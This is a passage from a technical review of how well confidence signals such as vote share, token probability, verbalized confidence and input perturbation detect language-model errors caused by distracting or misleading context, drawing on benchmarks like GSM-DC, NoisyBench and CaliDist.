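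GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. On those questions, the three models lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss. One remark that passed offered a discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller purchase. One that failed said that officials had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers. A model that lowers the player's score in response is arguably right, and the answer key wrong. If all its samples agree on the lower score, the confidence signal has not failed.

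The rerun is good evidence that plainly irrelevant remarks no longer cause strong models to fail at school arithmetic. It is weaker evidence of progress between 2024 and 2026. GPT-4o also lost almost no accuracy on the filtered questions, so the difference came from the filtering. A language model did the filtering and may have kept the remarks that are easiest for language models to ignore. This is less of a concern because a second, more lenient audit kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, and accuracy still did not drop significantly.

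*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* goes further and argues that models make a reasonable inference when they act on such remarks, since a questioner would be unlikely to mention unusually small fruit for no reason. This argument is less convincing for the kiwi problem, which asks how many kiwis Oliver has, because small kiwis still count toward the total. The rerun also measured only accuracy, not how confident the models were in their wrong answers.

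### More distractors and longer solutions

Both tests added a single remark to each problem. To vary the number of distractors and the length of the solution separately, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems from diagrams. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, works in three steps:

1. Software draws a network in which each point is a quantity and each arrow is an arithmetic relation, and picks out the chain of quantities that leads to the answer.
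2. It attaches between 1 and 15 further quantities that the answer does not depend on.
3. It turns the network into sentences about shops and campuses, and shuffles the relevant and irrelevant ones together.

The software has the correct chain, so it can check every line of a solution. Yang and colleagues count a solution's steps as correct only if every equation is right and uses only quantities already defined in the solution. They tested six models on 100 problems per setting. On problems with five reasoning steps, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

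Distractors did more damage in longer solutions. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate E with m distractors as roughly a power law,

E ∝ m^δ

where a larger δ means that errors grow faster. For Grok-3-Beta, δ was about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. The second figure does not fit the accuracies well. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by 3.8 between one distractor and fifteen, but the step error rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. The trend is plausible, since every extra step gives the model another chance to use the wrong quantity, but the exponents are not reliable enough for predictions.

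Distractors harmed final answers less than the steps behind them. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the strict answer format that models copied from the examples in the prompt. Luck may also have helped, because GSM-DC keeps numbers small by replacing each result with its remainder after division by 5, so 4 × 4 gives 1. With only five possible answers, a model that goes wrong midway can still reach the right one. Two wrong answers would also match a quarter of the time even if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong options. Repeated sampling on this benchmark would therefore overstate how much distractors make errors agree. Yang and colleagues did not report any repeated sampling.

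### Competition problems with distracting text

Distractors cause a larger loss on harder problems, and voting sometimes could not repair it. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) built NoisyBench, a benchmark that places distracting text before the questions of existing tests. These tests include AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition. The distracting text was a random document, a random chat history or a passage that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to resemble the problem without helping to solve it. The researchers filtered out passages that changed the answer or gave it away.

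| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Purpose-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 56.0 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 26.7 |

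These scores are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Lee and colleagues set k to 8 for tests that don't specify a number. The scores are therefore comparable to the 99.7% in the study by Shi and colleagues, but not to the accuracy of a vote, which could be lower. When DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 76.0 to 41.4, the right answer disappeared from every attempt on about a third of the problems, so a vote among those attempts could not have recovered it.

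Random documents lowered accuracy more than purpose-written passages did for both Gemini models and for gpt-oss-120b. Each problem is worth 3.3 points on a set this small, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence. Still, a random document is very unlikely to suggest a specific answer to a competition problem, so much of the drop in accuracy probably has another cause. There is no obvious reason for the resulting wrong answers to agree with each other, but Lee and colleagues did not report how often they did.

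All seven models date from 2025, and AI systems have become much better at mathematics since then. The table shows that reasoning models could be distracted, but it doesn't measure how often the best current ones are.

### Does rising entropy flag the wrong answers?

Lee and colleagues also measured how models' uncertainty changed as the number of distractors grew from zero to ten, using only purpose-written distractors. They calculated entropy at each token from the ten most likely candidates and scored each response by its ten most uncertain tokens. This score rose steadily as they added distractors, whereas in question answering, adding an irrelevant document had lowered the uncertainty scores.

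A rising average does not show that the score can be used to detect wrong answers, since the AUROC stays the same if distractors raise every score equally. Lee and colleagues did not plot right and wrong answers separately. They also do not say in the text which tests the curve is based on, so it may not be specific to mathematics.

Longer responses may account for some of the rise in entropy. In a separate analysis, models wrote more reasoning when a distractor resembled the question more closely. A longer response has more tokens, so its ten highest token entropies will tend to be larger even if the typical token's entropy has not risen.

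### Signals on ordinary mathematics problems

Without distractors, sampling agreement and token probability rank answers about equally well, and small models' stated confidence does much worse. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K and the harder competition problems in MATH. The table gives the average AUROC.

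| Signal | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, five samples | 0.664 | 0.795 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.667 | 0.790 |
| Average probability of the answer tokens | 0.609 | 0.742 |
| Average probability of all tokens | 0.611 | 0.690 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.549 | 0.574 |

The probability of the whole response performed as well as five samples with a fraction of the compute, but perhaps only because longer responses have lower probabilities and wrong solutions tend to be longer. Li and colleagues note that the advantage of whole-response probability disappears when right and wrong responses have similar lengths. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) supports this explanation. On 500 GSM8K problems, response length alone had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 to 0.72 for token entropy, and combining the two did no better than length alone.

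The whole-response probability is also useless as an estimate of the chance that an answer is correct. On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it was off by 50 percentage points on average, because it is nearly always close to 0 or 1. Self-consistency was off by 29 points on GSM8K and 16 on MATH.

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) traced a different flaw in the probability of the final answer in five open models. That probability depends on the reasoning the model has already written, so an answer that follows from a mistake can still have a probability close to 1. Averaging over the whole solution gave better-calibrated confidence than the answer tokens alone for every model and question set they tried. Li and colleagues' calibration results agree, even though the answer tokens ranked the MATH answers better.

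P(True) does poorly on arithmetic, though it does relatively well on repeated errors in question answering. On SVAMP, a set of short word problems, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.57 for P(True) and 0.84 for both semantic entropy and predictive entropy. *The Alignment Tax* reports 0.61 for P(True) on 200 GSM8K problems.

### Reasoning models rate their own answers better

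Verbalized confidence looks much stronger in models that reason at length. Del and colleagues tested three such models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Their mathematics questions came from GSM8K, the mathematics part of the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, and 60 AIME problems. When they drew several samples, they averaged the stated confidence of those that gave the majority answer. They also tried a combined score, the mean of that confidence and the vote share. The table gives the average AUROC by number of samples.

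| Signal | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Vote share | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |

Two samples with the combined score did better than eight with either signal alone. The exact weights made little difference as long as both signals were included. Combining them helps because they often rank answers differently, particularly in mathematics and with few samples. In a separate comparison of prompts, asking the model plainly for its confidence gave an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for asking it to reflect on its certainty.

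Verbalized confidence did better on easy problems and vote share did better on hard ones, which the averages don't show. With eight samples on GSM8K, the easier set, verbalized confidence scored 0.775 and vote share 0.707. On AIME, vote share scored 0.900 and verbalized confidence 0.817. The AIME figures are unstable because the set has only 60 problems, and a model that solves most of them makes few errors. For gpt-oss-20b with one sample, the AUROC of verbalized confidence was 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.21.

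On GSM8K, extra samples barely improved the AUROC of Qwen3-30B-A3B's vote share, which was 0.570 with two samples and 0.597 with eight. This suggests that the model repeated most of its wrong answers. One possible explanation is that a strong model's few mistakes on easy problems are misreadings, which recur each time it reads the question, whereas its mistakes on hard problems come from long calculations that fail in different places. If so, the good AIME result would not carry over to distractors, because mistakes like subtracting the small kiwis are misreadings.

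### What each signal would do with a misleading remark

In the kiwi problem, vote share misses the error if most solutions subtract the five. The probability of the final answer might miss it too, because once a solution contains "88 − 5 = 83", getting the total of 185 takes only simple addition.

Any uncertainty should appear earlier, where the solution starts to subtract. An average over the whole solution would almost hide it. For example, if the model gives one token in a 100-token solution a probability of 0.5 and the rest a probability of 1, the geometric mean is 0.993. A score that uses only the most uncertain tokens, like the one Lee and colleagues used, would be more likely to detect it. But no score based on token probabilities can help if the model is confident when it starts to subtract.

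Verbalized confidence depends on whether the model reconsiders the remark when it rates its answer. Combining that confidence with vote share improves the ranking only when at least one of them drops. Two samples that both answer 185 with 95% confidence would get a combined score of 0.975.

An alternative to counting answers is to check the steps. Yang and colleagues had a model build its solution step by step while a second model, specially trained for this, scored each partial solution. This raised accuracy by up to 6.29% on kinds of problems that the training had not covered. The method requires training examples with known correct steps, which are easy to generate for GSM-DC but harder to find elsewhere.

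Lee and colleagues found one internal signal that did differ between right and wrong answers when a distractor was present. They used simple problems with irrelevant details added, such as a question about a cat and a dog that also gives a 46% probability that the animals have certain weights. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking answered wrongly, it directed much more of its attention to the distractor's tokens than when it answered correctly. They did not calculate an AUROC for this difference. A system could use the difference as a warning only if it already knew which part of the prompt was the distractor.

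## Does changing the input reveal errors that resampling repeats?

Changing the input can reveal a repeated error, but only if the change affects whatever caused it. In an experiment, answers to eight redrawn versions of a chart indicated errors better than eight answers sampled from one version. The idea is harder to apply to text because removing a passage removes information along with any distraction, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean the original was wrong.

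### Which changes can break the agreement

Rewording a question leaves the passages in the prompt, so the model is likely to repeat a wrong answer that comes from one of them. Removing or replacing that passage, or reordering several passages, changes the cause of the error.

The table gives invented answers to two questions, with five samples per prompt. The Lincoln prompt includes the sentence about his son Robert, who was born in 1843. The World Cup prompt includes an accurate report of the 2022 final, which took place after the model's training ended.

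| Prompt | When was Abraham Lincoln born? | Who won the 2022 World Cup? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1843, five times | Argentina, five times |
| Question reworded | 1843, five times | Argentina, five times |
| Passage removed | 1809, five times | France, five times |
| Right answer | 1809 | Argentina |

Removing the passage exposes the error about Lincoln. But it also changes the answer about the World Cup, where the passage was right and the model's own knowledge was out of date. The samples agree equally well in both columns, so the change shows only that the answer depends on the passage. Deciding which answer to trust requires another rule, such as the one used in Soudani and colleagues' correction, which is to trust the document.

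Reordering avoids part of this difficulty because it keeps all the information in the prompt. In MisleadQA, models chose the lure 3.9% of the time when the correct passage came before the false one and 38.1% when it came after, so swapping the two must have changed at least 34% of the answers. An answer based on a helpful passage should usually stay the same after the swap. But reordering cannot help when the prompt has only one passage, and it is unlikely to help when nothing else in the prompt contradicts the false one.

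With several passages, the result also depends on how many of the new prompts still contain the distractor. Suppose there are four passages, and a model gives the lure a probability of 0.90 when the distractor is present and 0.05 when it is absent. Leaving out each passage in turn produces four prompts, three of which still contain the distractor. The lure's average probability is then 0.69, so it would usually still win a vote, though with less agreement than before. Showing the passages one at a time puts the distractor in only one of the four prompts and lowers the average to 0.26, but the model can no longer combine facts from different passages.

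### Eight drawings of one chart

Charts allow a cleaner test because a program can redraw the same data in another style without changing the right answer. Khanbayov and Kurban generated three sets of 350 chart questions and drew each chart in eight styles, varying features such as the plotting library, colours and fonts. Three vision-language models answered each question once per drawing and, for comparison, eight times from a single drawing at temperature 0.7.

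The table gives accuracy in percent and the AUROC of each confidence signal. For numerical questions, the median answer replaced the majority vote.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer | 64.4 | 57.1 | 56.3 |
| Accuracy, eight samples of one drawing | 64.4 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| Accuracy, eight drawings | 70.1 | 62.6 | 62.4 |
| AUROC, agreement across samples | 0.771 | 0.797 | 0.750 |
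| AUROC, agreement across drawings | 0.864 | 0.858 | 0.907 |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.771 | 0.867 | 0.875 |

Resampling barely changed accuracy, while redrawing raised it by about 6 percentage points. For all three models, agreement across drawings also predicted correctness better than agreement across samples did. It was a better predictor than token probability for two of the models and about as good for the third.

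Much of the disagreement between drawings came from the plotting library. Answers differed for 45.7% of pairs of drawings from different libraries and 35.5% of pairs from the same library. Bar labels had less than half as much effect, and most other features had no effect that Khanbayov and Kurban could distinguish from noise.

A software fault tested this by accident. It made the program draw every chart in an earlier run with the same library, although other features still varied. In that run, agreement across drawings had an AUROC 0.054 lower than agreement across samples. After the repair, it was 0.102 higher. So eight versions of an input are more informative than eight samples only if the versions differ in something that affects the model's errors.

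Changing the drawing style did not reveal every error. When all eight drawings led to the same answer, that answer was wrong 8% to 14% of the time, depending on the model.

Khanbayov and Kurban also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B in five runs on its own majority answers for five types of chart, without telling it which answers were right. The accuracy of the vote fell in every run, by 4 to 21 points on the chart types used in training and by 10 to 27 points on two other types. With a single drawing, accuracy on the training types rose in two runs, by at most 1 point. The training rewarded the model for repeating its majority answer even when that answer was wrong. This concentrates the errors, which makes the agreement threshold for certifying an answer less reliable. The result comes from only one model and may depend on the task, since earlier work on natural images reported gains from a similar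 method.

The chart experiment supports the general prediction that varying a shared condition can expose errors that resampling repeats. It does not show how well removing passages would work, because the charts contained no distractors and every drawing kept all the data, whereas removing a passage may remove the only evidence for the right answer. Reordering passages is more like redrawing a chart, since it changes the presentation but keeps the content.

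### Different questions about the same fact

Text has its own version of redrawing, which is to ask for the same fact in several ways. Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, developed a method called DiverseAgentEntropy that goes beyond paraphrase. To check when Lincoln was born, for example, it might also ask how old he was when he became president. The method has four steps:

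1. The model generates varied questions that all require the target fact.
2. Five copies of the model, called agents, each answer a different question and then the original one.
3. Agents that disagree compare answers in pairs, and each may keep or revise its own. This stops when all of them agree, when every agent has kept its answer for two rounds, or at a fixed limit.
4. The method computes the entropy of the final answers, giving less weight to agents that changed their minds often.

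An agent that changed its answer r times over R rounds gets a weight proportional to R − r + 1. After four rounds, an agent that changed its answer twice would have three-fifths the weight of one that never changed.

Feng and colleagues tested Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B on five question sets. Across all questions, the method had an AUROC of 0.833 for Claude and 0.713 for Llama, compared with 0.792 and 0.694 for semantic entropy with five samples, but it required more model calls. Both the varied questions and the discussion contributed to the gain.

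The agents' first answers show how much the wording of a question can matter. On questions where all five agents eventually agreed on the right answer, an average of 19% of their first answers were wrong. Feng and colleagues examined 45 such cases and attributed 20% to added context that, much like a distractor, was more closely associated with a different answer.

But the questions came without passages. If each agent received the same misleading passage, varying the questions would leave the distractor in place. All five agents might start with the wrong answer it suggests. The discussion would then end immediately, because it stops once they agree, and the entropy would be zero. Even without passages, agreement was sometimes misleading. On 50 questions that the model could not answer, the agents settled on a wrong answer 10% of the time. They agreed on "I don't know" 54% of the time and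 failed to agree in the other 36%.

### Adding distractors on purpose

Another approach is to add distractors and measure how far the answer moves. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, did this for tasks with a fixed list of options. For each option the model did not choose, their method adds at least one distractor that favours it, in one of three styles:

- An assertion presents the option as fact, for instance by writing that Wikipedia claims it is the answer.
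- A probe asks whether the answer could be that option.
- A corrupted sample has a misleading remark inside the material itself, such as a sentence stating that it contradicts the sentence before it.

Let p be the model's confidence in its original answer, and suppose it then answers k prompts with distractors. The method calculates two quantities:

μ = (sum of the confidences in answers that differ from the original) / k

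δ = |p − average confidence over the k prompts|

So μ is high if the model confidently changes its answer, and δ is high if its confidence moves. They combine into a reliability score,

λ = (1 − μ) / δ

with a tiny constant added to δ to avoid division by zero. After rescaling λ to run from 0 to 10, the method multiplies p by a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with λ:

new confidence = p / (1 + e^(−β(λ − α)))

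It fits α and β on 200 labelled examples per task. In one of the paper's illustrations, α is 2 and β is 1. A model starts at 0.90 confidence and mostly keeps its answer (μ = 0.1), but its average confidence falls to 0.40. This gives δ = 0.5, λ = 1.8 and a new confidence of 0.41.

The formula can wrongly give a better score to a model that accepts every suggestion than to one that accepts none. A model that changes its answer every time, with confidence moving only from 0.90 to 0.91, has μ = 0.91 and δ = 0.01, so λ is 9 before rescaling. A model that never changes its answer, but whose confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.70, has a λ of only 5.

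Jawad and Caragea tested the method on seven sets of 1,000 questions, covering inference between sentences, paraphrases, common sense, topic labels and algebra. They used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The baselines included vote share and entropy from 15 samples, the model's raw probability, verbalized confidence and temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities with one fitted number.

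The method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 23% to 7%. With assertions, the gap for Qwen3-8B was 3.8 percentage points, compared with 26.1 for vote share. This comparison favours the new method because, unlike vote share, it used labelled examples to adjust its scores. Temperature scaling also used labelled data, and its gap for Llama-3.1-8B was 7.4 points, compared with 4.4 for assertions.

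AUROC gives a fairer comparison, since it depends only on ranking. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Question set | Vote share | Raw probability | Assertions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Yahoo Answers topics | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| MSciNLI (scientific sentences) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Twitter PPDB (paraphrases) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Vote share was barely better than guessing here, even though the original prompts contained no distractors. Adding distractors separated right answers from wrong ones better than vote share did on all four sets. It also took fewer calls, as few as three for a question with four options.

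The advantage mostly disappears in mathematics. On GSM8K, adding misleading numbers gave a slightly smaller gap between confidence and accuracy than vote share did, but a worse Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so it also penalizes confidence that fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. Lower is better, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.141 with misleading numbers and 0.078 with vote share. On the algebra set, vote share also had the better Brier score for three of the four open models.

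These experiments added distractors to clean prompts, so they measure how easily a suggestion sways the model. They do not test prompts in which a passage has already led the model to a wrong answer. A model that follows any suggestion would probably abandon that answer when given another suggestion, and the method would flag it. But a model swayed by a detailed passage might resist a bare claim about what Wikipedia says, and its wrong answer would then look stable. The prompts with assertions and probes also labeled the addition a hint and told the model to rely on its own reasoning, a warning that does not usually come with retrieved passages.

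Yadkori and colleagues had already put candidate answers into the prompt in 2024, in a method called iterative prompting. Feng and colleagues adopted an assumption from that work, that a model which knows an answer has a fixed underlying belief about it. On this assumption, an answer that changes when the prompt mentions a rival answer is probably not firm knowledge. A distractor complicates the test because the original prompt already contains a candidate answer, the lure, which may have changed the model's first answer before the test begins.

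### Signals from inside the model

Some methods measure uncertainty inside the model that the sampled answers do not show. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sampled five answers and grouped them by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but scored each group by raw logits instead of probabilities, treating higher logits as greater confidence. When all five answers had the same meaning, semantic entropy was zero, so its AUROC was 0.5, while the logit-based score had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 across two models and two question sets.

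That is a modest improvement on the cases where agreement is uninformative, but the prompts contained no distractors. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the false passage about "Oliver Trump" raised the model's logits. If other misleading passages do the same, this score would rate the false answer they suggest as more reliable than the model's original answer.

Attention to earlier tokens is another possible signal. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) adapted RAUQ, which combines each token's probability with the model's attention to the previous token. Their version uses attention to the input instead. On passages that contradicted themselves, it had an AUROC of 0.722 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.469 for semantic entropy. Most of this gain came from RAUQ itself, which scored 0.709. Hajji and colleagues tuned one setting to maximize AUROC on their test sets, which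 favours both versions.

A more serious problem for detecting lures is that Hajji and colleagues count an answer as right if it follows the passage, even when the passage is false, so repeating a lure from a false passage would count as a success. Their method also treats low attention to the input as a warning sign, but Lee and colleagues found that in simple problems with distractors, wrong answers came with more attention to the distracting text.

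Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, varied the model as well as the input. They fine-tuned five adapters, which are small add-ons, for the same base model, using different settings and resamples of the training data. Each adapter gives every candidate answer a probability, and the lowest and highest of the five form a range. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above every other answer's highest. For example, it would commit to an answer with a range of 0.6 to 0.9 if the closest rival's range were 0.1 to 0.3, but not if one adapter gave the first answer only 0.4 and the rival 0.5, because the ranges would then overlap.

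The researchers then replaced the passages that supported the answers. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, Gemma-2-9B committed to an answer on 47.6% of questions with the original passages and 3.6% with the replacements. On the multiple-choice questions in OpenBookQA, the rate fell less across three models, from 87–92% to 65–71%, and the answers they still committed to remained accurate.

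For Gemma on CoQA, the lower end of the leading answer's range distinguished replaced passages from original ones with an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.698 for semantic entropy with its usual grouping method. A simpler measure of disagreement among the same five adapters scored 0.854, so most of the gain over semantic entropy came from having several adapters.

This is good evidence that the adapters disagree when the supporting passage is missing. It is weaker evidence about lures, because the experiment replaced that passage without planting a particular wrong answer. A passage that clearly states a false answer could lead all five adapters to it, and the system would then commit to that answer with confidence.

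### Does a second model help if it reads the same passage?

A second model can help when it makes different mistakes from the first, but giving both models the same passage makes this less likely. In MisleadQA, models given false passages choose the lure 75% of the time on average. If two models each choose it at that rate on the same set of questions, they must both choose it on at least 50% of them. On those questions, their agreement would look like independent confirmation of a false answer.

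Two models are more able to disagree when the passages are about the wrong year or person. At the average lure rate of 29%, they might share nearly all their errors or none. If the errors were independent, both models would choose the lure on about 8% of questions. The actual overlap depends on whether the same passages mislead both models, which the average rates do not show.

Discussion between models helps only if at least one of them starts with a different answer. Feng and colleagues tested a case where one agent kept giving the most plausible wrong answer, and performance fell only slightly. The other four agents had no misleading passage in their prompts, so they could still outvote the fifth.

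A second model that sees only the question and the answer, like the verifier in Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe, doesn't see the distractor context behind the repeated errors. But it doesn't see useful context either, so on the World Cup question, a model whose training ended before the final might reject the correct answer, Argentina.

Giving the second model passages from a separate search would let it check recent facts without relying on the original passage. This works only if the new sources are independent, because if they copied the same false report, both models would have the same distractor in their prompts.
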